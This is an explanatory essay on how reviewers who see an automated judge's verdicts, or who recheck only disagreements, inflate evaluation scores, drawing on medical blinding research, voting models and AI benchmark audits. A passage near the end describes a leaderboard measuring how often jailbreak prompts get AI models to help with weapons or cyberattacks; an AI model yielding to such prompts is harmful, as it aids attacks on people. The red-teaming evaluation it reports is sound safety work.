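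The same group's 2013 review covered measurement scales, on which the assessor gives a score instead of a yes or no. Non-blinded assessors shifted the treatment effect in the treatment's favour by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration in earlier reviews at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The 68% is presumably for measurement scales, because the exaggeration was 36% for yes-or-no outcomes and, in a third review, 27% (a ratio of 0.73) for the time until some event.

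Chance doesn't explain all the variation between the trials behind these averages. The share it doesn't explain, measured by I², ranged from 24% to 46% across the three reviews. Some assessors in these trials were probably swayed much more than the average, and others hardly at all.

### Does it matter that the outcomes were subjective?

*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* defines an outcome as subjective when an observer uses judgment to assess it or when patients report it themselves. It would make sense for bias to concentrate in these outcomes, since an assessor who hopes a drug works has little room to act on that hope when recording whether a patient has died.

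The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the argument for it. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes and found that lack of blinding made no difference on average (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.13). Studies of this type usually compare trials that blinded their assessors with other trials that didn't, and these trials can differ in many other ways. The lack of an average difference could therefore come from including objective outcomes or from the weaker design.

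*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, covered comparisons both between trials and within them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the between-trial comparisons drew on 1,579 trials and leaned toward exaggerated effects without blinding, and the results were similar for subjective outcomes alone. The review rated this evidence as low certainty. It rated the within-trial comparisons, in which the same patients were judged both blind and not blind, as moderate certainty, even though they came from only three studies.

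### One expert, then eight blind annotators

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a research field's papers up to a certain date and asked them to predict the field's next ideas. A judge model then compared each prediction with later papers and decided whether any paper had realised it. The researchers twice asked people to check such decisions. Both checks used an earlier run of the benchmark with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, so neither measures the accuracy of the judges that produced the published scores.

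| | Earlier check | Blind check |
|---|---|---|
| People | One expert | Eight authors and members of the research group |
| Judge's verdict and reasons | Shown when the expert reconsidered disagreements | Withheld |
| Prediction–paper pairs | 80 | 340 |
| Judge's matches that people confirmed | 36 of 40 (90%) | 45.6% |
| Agreement between people | Not measurable | Fleiss' kappa 0.135 |

The expert in the earlier check first labelled all 80 pairs blind. The expert then returned to the pairs where the judge had decided differently, read its verdicts and reasons, and reconsidered. The published figures include only the final labels, so readers can't compare them with the blind labels to isolate the effect of seeing the verdicts.

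This procedure can only raise agreement with the judge. Suppose the expert at first confirmed 28 of the judge's 40 matches, then reopened the other 12 and changed eight of them. Agreement would rise from 70% to 90%. Even if all eight changes were right, some of the 28 agreements may also have been mistakes, and nobody reopened those. So reconciliation inflates the score even when the expert considers each reopened case fairly, and any deference to the judge's written reasons inflates it further. Li and colleagues call the 90% optimistic and do not cite it as the judge's precision, the share of its matches that are correct.

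Blinding may explain some of the fall from 90% to 46%, but so may a difference in general strictness. Sampling luck is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for 36 out of 40 runs from about 77% to 96%. The published figures allow a rough check on strictness. The judge accepted about 1.7% of all the pairs in the pool from which the expert's sample came. If the blind annotators confirmed 45.6% of those, the pairs that both accepted make up about 0.8% of the pool. Li and colleagues also estimate that the judge found only 4.3% of the annotators' matches (its recall). The annotators would then have accepted about 18% of all pairs, including about 18% of those that the judge had rejected.

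The expert had accepted six of the 40 rejected pairs in the earlier sample, or 15%. On pairs the judge rejected, then, the blind annotators were about as generous as the expert. They were much harder only on pairs the judge had accepted, which is not what a simple difference in strictness would produce. (This assumes that the 1.7% also holds for the blind check, and the uncertainty in the recall estimate alone would allow anything from 11% to 30% in place of 18%.)

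Exposure would produce that pattern, but so would noise. Annotators who often guess will miss many true matches and still accept some false ones, and a kappa of 0.135 suggests that the annotators guessed a lot, or at least that each interpreted the task in their own way. When two annotators disagree about a pair, at least one of them must also disagree with the judge. The annotators had only brief instructions, whereas the judge's prompt defined every score level and included worked examples. The kappa was calculated from just 30 pairs that had two or more labels.

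Blinding may therefore explain anywhere from a small part to most of the 44-point fall. I wouldn't use either figure as the judge's precision. The procedure that produced the 90% could only raise it, and the people whose labels produced the 46% agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

### Fifty geological documents, labelled five times

Gans Combe (2026), in *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache*, examined how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted scanned uranium exploration documents into six broad types and 26 finer ones. People labelled the same 50 documents in three passes. Experts from an industrial partner made the first pass. Specialist freelancers then re-examined every label under a written charter with explicit decision rules. In the third pass, three geoscience annotators in different regions, who had no contact with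 one another, used only the charter, without seeing Gemini's labels or the results of the earlier passes.

| Human labels | Agreement with Gemini, broad types | Agreement with Gemini, finer types |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 92% | 60% |
| Second pass | 82% | 46% |
| Blind annotator A | 84% | 48% |
| Blind annotator B | 80% | 74% |
| Blind annotator C | 84% | 42% |
| Majority of the three | 84% | 48% |

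Blinding does not explain the drop in Gemini's score on broad types, so this result is less like the forecasting study's than it first appears. Gemini's score dropped as the labelling became more careful and then blind, but the drop on broad types came before the blind annotation, between two passes that were not clearly blind to earlier work. The freelancers were revising existing labels, and Gans Combe does not state whether the partner's experts could see Gemini's labels.

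A single classification rule is enough to explain the whole drop in agreement, without any effect from blinding. The charter puts every location map under "basemap" at the broad level. The partner's experts had identified several documents as location maps at the finer level but left them under a thematic heading, such as geological map, at the broad level. When Gans Combe applied only that rule to the first-pass labels, agreement with Gemini fell from 46 documents to 41, the same number as in the second pass.

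The blind annotators confirm that the revised labels are reproducible under the charter. All three gave the same broad type to 46 of the 50 documents (Fleiss' kappa 0.93), and their majority label matched Gemini's on 42, compared with 41 for the second pass. But they used the same charter as the freelancers, so the shared instructions could explain the similarity. Gans Combe also hasn't yet compared the two sets of labels document by document, and the totals can be similar even when the labels differ.

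The filing rule does not explain the results for the finer types, where agreement with Gemini stays at 60% after the correction. Exposure could have contributed to the lower figures in the second pass, but differences between people are large enough to account for them. Agreement with Gemini varied by 32 points among the three blind annotators, who worked under identical conditions, while it fell by 14 points from the first pass to the second. Annotator B, who was blind, agreed with Gemini on 74% of documents, more than the first-pass experts did, so a team that had hired only B would have concluded that blind labelling improved Gemini's score. B agreed less often with the other two blind annotators (58% and 60%) than with Gemini.

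Whatever caused it, the relabelling affected the paper's main comparison. Gans Combe had trained a small image classifier on Gemini's labels to see whether it could replace the paid model. A working version of the study compared the classifier's 90% agreement with Gemini's labels to Gemini's 92% agreement with the first-pass experts, which made the two look nearly equal. The classifier scored 76% and Gemini 82% when both were measured against the second-pass labels on the same 50 documents. Fifty documents are too few to tell whether that six-point gap is real, but the classifier's score was about 14 points lower against the human labels than against Gemini's.

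### The same direction, on different scales

In both the medical and AI results, the blind labels were less favourable. Only the trials give good reason to think that reviewers' knowledge caused the difference. In the forecasting study, it probably contributed, but by an unknown amount. In the geological study, the broad labels would probably have changed just as much without blinding.

The 36% from medicine can't serve as an estimate for AI evaluations because it is a change in odds, and its size in percentage points depends on the starting rate. If blind reviewers accept 50% of a model's outputs, a shift of that size would raise the rate to 61%, but it would raise a 95% rate only to 97%.

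The information that could bias the judgment also differs. An unblinded trial assessor knows which group a patient belongs to and may hope that the treatment works, whereas the forecasting expert read a specific verdict and the reasons for it.

Both AI studies also lack a full counterpart to the control group. A team comparing two models could create one by having blind and non-blind reviewers label both models' outputs. A reviewer's strictness would then lower both models' scores, and most of its effect would cancel out in the difference between them, as it does between treated patients and controls.

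A team whose labels came from unblinded reviewers can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount for bias. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* states that even in medicine, no analytical technique reliably corrects for this kind of bias once it has entered a study. The trials with two assessors could measure the bias only because a blinded assessor had also judged the same patients.

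## Why can exposed reviewers agree more and still be less accurate?

Two reviewers agree when they are both right or when they make the same mistake. Reviewers who have seen the same wrong suggestion are more likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. A simple model shows when this happens and when exposure instead makes labels more accurate.

### A reviewer who follows the machine half the time

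Suppose a machine suggests a label for every item. With probability a, a reviewer adopts the suggestion. Otherwise the reviewer judges alone and is right with probability q. The chance of a correct label is then:

- a + (1 − a)q when the machine is right, because adopting its label also gives the correct answer
- (1 − a)q when the machine is wrong, because only a reviewer who judges alone can be right

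Researchers who study voting have long used this model for voters who may follow an opinion leader. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) gave an early version in which the leader and the voters are equally accurate. Later versions allow their accuracy to differ, as it usually does between a machine and its reviewers.

Suppose three reviewers choose between two equally common labels, "broken" and "sound". Working alone, each reviewer is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8). The machine is right 70% of the time, and each reviewer adopts its label half the time (a = 0.5). Apart from the shared suggestion, their errors are independent, and nobody favours either label.

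| | Blind | Exposed, machine right (70% of items) | Exposed, machine wrong (30% of items) | Exposed, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 0.80 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Two reviewers agree | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Majority of three is right | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 | 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 | 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352 | 0.786 |

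The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often the machine is right or wrong. For agreement, that is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.73. Every reviewer uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa rises from (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36 to (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46.

All of the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes. Two blind reviewers are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, while two exposed reviewers are both right on 61.5% and both wrong on 11.5%.

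The machine's score goes up as well. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

- against the blind majority, 0.7 × 0.896 + 0.3 × 0.104 = 0.66
- against the exposed majority, 0.7 × 0.972 + 0.3 × 0.648 = 0.87

The machine's true accuracy is 0.70 in both cases. The blind majority slightly underrates the machine because some of the majority's errors count against it. The exposed majority overrates it by 17 points. Schroeder and colleagues observed the same kind of inflation when they scored GPT-4 against reviewers who had seen its labels.

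Teams often send split votes to an adjudicator and accept unanimous ones, which doesn't help much when reviewers are exposed. Even if the adjudicator settled every split correctly, unanimous errors would remain on 6.6% of items, compared with 0.8% for blind reviewers.

Adding exposed reviewers doesn't help much either. Going from three reviewers to five raises the blind majority's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.942, but the exposed majority's only from 0.786 to 0.789. In still larger panels, the exposed majority's accuracy falls, eventually to 0.70, the machine's own accuracy. When the machine is wrong, each exposed reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, so the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger panel. That chance is (1 − a)q, and the same effect occurs whenever it is below one half, which for q = 0.8 means a above 0.375. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general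 condition for large groups of voters that reduces to the same threshold when there are two labels.

### Weaker influence, resistance and better machines

The result depends on the numbers chosen. The table below keeps three reviewers with q = 0.8 and varies the machine or how reviewers respond to it.

| Situation | One reviewer right | Agreement | Kappa | Majority right | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
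| Machine 70% accurate, blind | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Same machine, a = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Same machine, a = 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Same machine, reviewers contradict it 20% of the time | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Same machine, a = 0.5 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Machine 90% accurate, blind | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
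| Same machine, a = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

With a = 0.2, exposed reviewers agree slightly less often than blind reviewers, but their majority is less accurate and the machine's score is still too high. Following a machine that is worse than the reviewers makes each of them err more often, which lowers agreement, while following the same machine raises it. In this example, the net effect is lower agreement until a reaches about 0.27. A team therefore can't rule out influence just because agreement didn't rise.

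Resisting the machine's suggestions can be harmful too. Reviewers who contradict the machine 20% of the time, whatever it suggests, reject correct suggestions along with wrong ones, so its measured accuracy falls far below its true accuracy. Real sceptics are rarely that indiscriminate, but they also reject correct suggestions. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, AI sceptics let fewer errors through but rejected more of the correct figures.

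Exposure raises accuracy when reviewers can tell good suggestions from bad, or when the machine is more accurate than they are. The fifth row shows the first case, where the majority becomes more accurate even though the machine is less accurate than any of the reviewers. In the second case, if reviewers adopt the machine's labels at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, each reviewer becomes more accurate when the machine's accuracy exceeds q.

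The machine must be more accurate than that for exposure to improve the majority vote, because reviewers who share a source lose some of the benefit of voting. With a = 0.5, it must be right about 88% of the time. At 85%, exposure raises each reviewer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.825 but lowers the majority's from 0.896 to 0.879. *Are good leaders truly good* makes a related point about voters, that "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good".

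### A better consensus that still can't check the machine

In the last row of the table, exposure makes the labels slightly more accurate, so a team that only wants good labels might reasonably prefer the exposed ones. They are still unsuitable for measuring the machine's accuracy. On the items that the machine gets wrong, the blind majority gives the correct label 90% of the time, and the exposed majority only 35%. Most of the remaining errors in the exposed labels are the same ones the machine made, so scoring the machine against those labels counts these errors as correct answers.

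The score is also a poor measure of the machine's accuracy. With a = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a machine with true accuracy m would score 0.648 + 0.324m against the exposed reviewers' majority label. A machine that was right 90% of the time would score 0.94, and one that guessed at random would score 0.81.

Exposure also distorts comparisons between machines. Suppose a second machine is also 70% accurate and makes unrelated errors, but the reviewers never saw its labels. Measured against the exposed reviewers' majority labels in the original example, the second machine would score 0.61 and the first would score 0.87.

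### Estimating how often reviewers adopt

To estimate a, a team needs some items where it knows the machine is wrong, with some labels from blind reviewers and some from exposed ones. Blind reviewers will occasionally agree with the machine there by making the same mistake. Call that rate b. Exposed reviewers agree either because they adopt the label or because they judge alone and make the same mistake, so their rate is

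e = a + (1 − a)b, which gives a = (e − b)/(1 − b).

If blind reviewers agree with the wrong label 20% of the time and exposed reviewers 60%, then the adoption rate is a = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The 40-point difference understates this rate because some reviewers who adopted the label would have chosen it anyway.

If reviewers adopted good and bad suggestions equally often, the same formula would work on all items without anyone knowing which suggestions were wrong. But reviewers may well adopt bad suggestions less often, and adopting wrong labels is what lowers accuracy. Items where the machine is right also show little about adoption, because blind reviewers already agree with the machine on most of them.

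The estimate needs a fair amount of data. With 100 blind labels and 100 exposed ones, the 95% margin in this example is about ±0.13, and it is wider if only a few people supplied all the labels. That is precise enough to show that reviewers are following the machine, but not to correct the machine's score. A machine that scored 0.87 would be about 70% accurate if *a* were 0.5 and 80% accurate if *a* were 0.4.

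### Planting wrong suggestions

Real machine errors are hard to collect in advance, because finding them is usually the reason for hiring reviewers. A team can instead plant errors by attaching wrong suggestions to items whose answers it has already established, then mixing those items in with the ordinary work. The team also randomly chooses some reviewers to label the same items without suggestions, and their labels provide b.

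Beck and colleagues did this in their emissions study. They started with tables that experts had already labelled in a two-step process, and based the false figures on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. They had no blind group, so they couldn't measure *a* directly, but the acceptance rates set limits on it. Workers accepted 18% of the figures with garbled digits. Hardly anyone working alone would arrive at the same garbled number, so *b* is close to zero and *a* is about 0.18.

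Workers accepted 69% of the figures that broke a definition, and the limits on *a* are much looser for these figures. If nobody would have made that mistake alone, *a* would be 0.69. If half of the workers would have, *a* would be (0.69 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.38. If 69% would have, *a* would be 0, meaning the suggestion had no effect.

The gap between 18% and 69% also means that *a* is not a fixed trait of a reviewer, so the planted errors need to resemble the machine's real ones.

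A planted error must also read naturally, so that reviewers can't tell it was planted. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, altered true statements to see whether panels of three language models would notice. They audited the altered statements before any model judged them, and dropped one category, changed relationships, because the edits often read unnaturally. Their panels saw no suggestions, so the experiment measured shared blind spots and not adoption of suggestions. It still shows that a result on one kind of error is a poor guide to another, since the correlation between the judges' misses averaged 0.39 for altered numbers and 0.08 for statements that contradicted themselves.

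### Dependent reviewers

Statisticians call reviewers conditionally independent if, once you know an item's true label, knowing one reviewer's label doesn't help you predict another's. The exposed reviewers in the example are not conditionally independent, because each is wrong on 25% of items overall but on 46% of the items that a given colleague gets wrong.

Karge translates the adoption model into standard measures of dependence. The covariance between two reviewers' correctness is a²m(1 − m), where a is the probability that a reviewer adopts the machine's answer and m is the machine's accuracy. In the example, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0525, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. Halving a would reduce the covariance to a quarter of that value. The covariance doesn't depend on the reviewers' own skill, so hiring better reviewers doesn't change it unless they also follow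 the machine less.

Even so, reviewers' individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews earlier work on correlated votes, notes that different patterns of dependence can produce the same pairwise correlations but very different majority accuracy. If three reviewers are each right 75% of the time and each pair agrees 73% of the time, the majority could be right from 65.5% to 88.5% of the time. The 78.6% in the example holds only for reviewers who behave as the adoption model assumes.

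Blind reviewers aren't necessarily independent either, because blinding removes only the machine as a source of shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people who don't influence one another make unrelated errors, because they may share misleading evidence or the same way of thinking about a problem. Suppose blind reviewers are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, where the wording misleads everyone. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree 76% of the time and their majority is right only 85% of the time. They agree more than the exposed reviewers in the original example, even though none of them saw a suggestion.

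### Methods that assume independence

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists three common ways of combining labels that assume conditional independence: the majority vote, the weighted majority vote, and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each reviewer's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. A team using a majority vote makes this assumption when it treats each extra vote as new evidence, but not when it only counts the votes.

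The Dawid–Skene method estimates reviewers' accuracy from their agreement, so exposure can badly distort its estimates. If three reviewers are independent and equally accurate, 73% agreement implies that each is right 84% of the time. The exposed reviewers agree that often but are right only 75% of the time. The blind reviewers' 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy, which is correct. The method would therefore rate the exposed reviewers as more accurate than the blind ones. It would also put the chance that a unanimous exposed label is correct at over 99%, when the true figure is 89%.

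Nothing in the three exposed reviewers' labels would reveal the mistake. The independence model reproduces the frequency of every combination of labels exactly, so a check of its fit would find no problem. Given the labels of two exposed reviewers and the machine, the method would estimate the machine's accuracy at 96%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests and none is perfectly accurate. They use latent-class models, which treat the patient's true condition as unobserved and infer it from the pattern of test results. Tests that measure the same biomarker tend to fail on the same patients. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring this can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is.

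*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That ranking can reverse when reviewers copy from the machine. In the worked example, treating the machine's labels as the truth gives an estimated reviewer accuracy of 81%, which is closer to the real 75% than the independence model's 84%.

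Other models allow for dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues add terms for pairs of judges that tend to vote together, or a hidden factor that affects all the judges. They report better results than the standard methods on three sets of labels from language-model judges. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests another option for medical data, partly because the usual models with dependence are difficult to implement.

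The team can measure one influence that exposed reviewers share by recording the label the machine suggested for each item. It can then fit a model in which reviewers err independently given both the true label and the suggestion, as the reviewers in the example do. The model would still give wrong results if the reviewers also shared a misreading of the instructions.

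## Does choosing items by an automated check affect the labels?

An automated check can change an evaluation's result even if the reviewers are careful and never see the check's output, because it often determines which items they review and which of their labels they later reconsider. When people review only the items that a filter flagged, nobody finds out how many faults the filter missed. When they reconsider only the labels that contradict a model, their changes can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

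### A filter that picked 286 tasks out of 731

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. The pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI wanted to know whether failures reflected real limits of the models and whether passes reflected complete solutions.

An automated filter processed each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken. OpenAI then ran two reviews of those 286 tasks in parallel:

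- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, investigated each task inside its code repository. They could run tests, look at how models had failed, and search nearby code for conventions that might settle an ambiguous request. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
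- In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task, after training on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the edge cases. Each engineer judged the task before using the pipeline's analysis or a model's transcript. The engineers then assigned a label and a severity rating, and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

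OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. All of these percentages are shares of the 731 tasks, which assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are all sound. OpenAI reports no review of those 445. The engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 37% if 5% of them were broken, and to 40% if 10% were.

The filter probably missed some faults. The later SWE-Bench Pro V2 revision repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, including at least 194 that OpenAI's filter hadn't flagged. The revisers may also have improved tasks that were already usable, so 194 isn't a count of broken tasks the filter missed, but it is large compared with the assumed count of zero.

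The filter may also have missed tasks with lax tests more often than tasks with overly strict ones. It relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that check too little produce fewer failures than tests that are too strict.

Which tasks get flagged also depends on which models' attempts the filter processes. Suppose a task's tests accept only one function name, which the request never mentions. If the model whose attempts are filtered happens to use that name, the filter doesn't flag the task. The task then stays in the benchmark, and models that choose another name fail it. OpenAI doesn't name the models whose attempts it used.

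Reviewing only flagged tasks also leaves the engineers' error rate unknown. They called 87% of the flagged tasks broken. That would be strong evidence that those tasks were broken if the engineers called only 2% of unflagged tasks broken, but much weaker evidence if they called 40% broken. OpenAI takes the gap between 249 and 200 as a sign that the agent-assisted review was conservative, but the engineers may instead have called too many tasks broken.

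The final labels behind the 249 were also exposed labels, because the engineers assigned them after they had access to the pipeline's analysis. OpenAI doesn't say whether it stored their first judgments separately. If it did, it could still compute an independent consensus and count how many engineers changed their minds after seeing the analysis. A staged reveal, which locks the first label before showing anything else, would guarantee such a record. Without that record, some published figures are hard to interpret. For example, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent pipeline's fault categories in 74% of cases, but some of that overlap may come from engineers who had read the pipeline's analysis.

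### Rechecking only the disagreements

A check can also determine which finished labels are reviewed again. A team compares a model's outputs with human labels and asks someone to decide which was right in the cases where they differ. This seems sensible because those cases contain the known problems. Medical researchers call the practice discrepant analysis and have argued about it since at least the 1990s.

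Researchers had good reason to adopt this practice, because a new test for an infection may be better than the laboratory culture that serves as the standard. Each infection that the new test finds and the culture misses then counts as a false alarm, which makes the new test look worse than it is. To fix this, researchers retest the specimens on which the two methods disagree and use the results to correct the standard. They assume that both methods are right where they agree.

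Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected to using discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. He argued that the method overstates both sensitivity (the share of infected people a test detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears), even when a perfect third test settles the disagreements between the new test and culture. Suppose 100 people are infected. Culture detects 80 of them, the new test detects 90, and two are missed by both. The perfect test is run only on the disagreements, so it never checks those two people. The new test then appears to have detected 90 of 98 infections, or 92%, when it detected 90 of 100, or 90%.

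The same thing happens when people check a model's labels. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible labels. The human labels are wrong on 10% of items, the model is wrong on 10%, and their errors are unrelated:

| | Human label right | Human label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 |

With only two possible labels, the model's label and the human label also match when both are wrong. They match on 820 items, 810 where both are right and 10 where both are wrong, so the model's measured accuracy is 82%, below its true 90%.

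Now suppose reviewers recheck the 180 disagreements and get every one right. They correct the 90 wrong human labels on which the model was right. The model's score rises to 810 + 90 + 10 = 910 items, or 91%. The extra point comes from the ten items that both the model and the human labels got wrong, which nobody rechecked.

Reviewers who can see the model's answer may also give in when they shouldn't. If they wrongly concede 27 of the 90 cases where the model erred, its score rises to 937 items, or 93.7%. The table adds a second model that is also 90% accurate but makes unrelated errors, and whose disagreements nobody rechecked:

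| What happens to the 180 disagreements | Wrong labels left | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rechecks them | 100 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Reviewers get all of them right | 10 | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| Reviewers wrongly concede 27 | 37 | 93.7% | 87.0% |

Both rechecks improve the labels, but every remaining error favours the first model. Two equally good models end up almost two points apart after the perfect recheck and almost seven after the flawed one. A team that cleans up a benchmark by reviewing its own model's failures can unintentionally give that model this advantage.

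The example also shows why discrepant analysis had defenders. A perfect recheck reduces the error in the first model's score from eight points to one. Hadgu's later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, disputes the similar claim that estimates of specificity from this method are usually less biased than those based on culture, and that little bias remains.

How much bias remains depends on how often the model and the human labels make the same mistake. Suppose each is still wrong on 100 of the 1,000 items, but they share 40 of those errors because confusing wording misleads both. A perfect recheck of the disagreements would then put the model's accuracy at 94%, four points too high. With only two possible labels, the overstatement after a perfect recheck equals the share of items on which both are wrong, which can't be found by looking at disagreements.

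Laboratories still handle disagreements in different ways. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, researchers ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed, then used the majority result as the reference for scoring both tests. When the first two agreed, their result was the majority, so any error they shared became part of the reference. The researchers also reported the plain agreement between the two tests, without claiming either was correct.

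*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing the original score and describing the recheck beside it. They could also follow *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, which gives discrepant testing as an example of how researchers introduce bias. It prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to "sensitivity" and "specificity" when a test has been compared only with an imperfect standard.

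### Three rechecks of AI labels

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measured how easily people can get leading AI models to help with weapons or cyberattacks by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An automated evaluator decided whether each attempt had worked. To validate it, five members of the research organisation's red team, who specialise in attacking AI systems, labelled 600 attempts. Their labels differed from the evaluator's on 84 of them.

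Reviewers then relabelled all 84 cases blind. They saw only the request and the response, without the evaluator's verdict, the original label or the direction of the disagreement. They changed 18 labels. Sixteen were among the 74 cases that the labeller had marked as jailbreaks but the evaluator had not, and two were among the ten that only the evaluator had marked as jailbreaks.

| | Before the recheck | After the recheck |
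|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 516 of 600 (86.0%) | 534 of 600 (89.0%) |
| Jailbreaks the evaluator missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Failed attempts it counted as jailbreaks | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

All three figures improved, and none could have got worse. The 18 changes may all be correct, since blinding gave the reviewers little reason to side with the evaluator. But the reviewers did not give the 516 agreements the same scrutiny. The effect is clearest for GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. The labellers had originally counted five of 100 jailbreak attempts as successful, while the evaluator had counted all five as failures. The reviewers reclassified all five as failures. Nobody rechecked the 93 attempts that both the labellers and the evaluator had counted as failures.

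The remaining bias is probably small if the labellers' mistakes were unrelated to the evaluator's. The evaluator was wrong on about one attempt in nine by the final labels, so 18 corrected mistakes would suggest only about two more among the agreements. But the mistakes could be related, because the labellers weren't specialists in chemistry or biology and had to judge whether a technical answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. Both they and the evaluator could wrongly accept a fluent answer with little substance.

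A recheck of only disagreements can also unblind its reviewers. If there are only two labels, a reviewer who knows that every item is a disagreement and remembers their own earlier label can work out the evaluator's verdict. Timm and colleagues don't say whether the original labellers took part in the second pass, or whether the reviewers knew how the 84 items had been chosen. Including some agreements would have kept reviewers from working out the verdicts this way, and would have tested the agreements as well.

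Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, started with a stronger design, in which two reviewers labelled 200 documents without seeing the benchmark's labels or the model's outputs. They agreed on 197. The model and the benchmark disagreed on 25 documents. A second review, which the paper doesn't describe as blind, covered 18 of these, chosen because the benchmark label looked as if it might be wrong. The reviewers decided it was wrong in 15 cases, and the other ten disagreements still counted as model errors.

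That selection was narrower than ordinary discrepant analysis, because it reopened mainly the cases most likely to be decided in the model's favour. It was also unnecessary, because the reviewers had already labelled all 200 documents blind. Their labels for the 175 documents on which the model and the benchmark agreed could have revealed errors the two shared. The paper doesn't report how many they revealed, but Dobrovolskyi has released the blind worksheets, so others could count them.

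Dobrovolskyi reports a final accuracy of 90.8% on 195 documents, after excluding five ambiguous ones. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The model matched the benchmark on 175 documents, and 15 corrections in its favour would bring that to 190. Even if all five excluded documents were among those 190, the model would be right on 185 of 195, or 94.9%. The reported 90.8% is possible if the model was also wrong in most of the 15 cases, since with seven categories the model and the benchmark could give a document different labels that were both wrong.

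The third project, Wang and Sang's *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), first made the mistake and then measured its effect. AI models use tools by writing requests that other software must recognise. When the software misses a request, a model that tried to use a tool looks like one that never tried. Wang and Sang used a simple pattern-matching classifier to count these missed requests, then had a person label 98 of the outputs without seeing the classifier's labels.

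The annotator disagreed with the classifier on 13 outputs. Wang and Sang had these outputs reviewed again, showing only the passage the classifier had matched. Ten labels changed, all toward the classifier's. Kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.94, and the classifier's precision from 70% to 95%.

Twelve of the 13 original disagreements had a clear explanation. In 11, the tool request came after a block of code, and the annotator had apparently stopped reading too soon. In the twelfth, the worksheet had cut off the output before the request began. But Wang and Sang don't treat the 0.94 as a measure of reliability, because their rule for selecting items meant that agreement could only rise.

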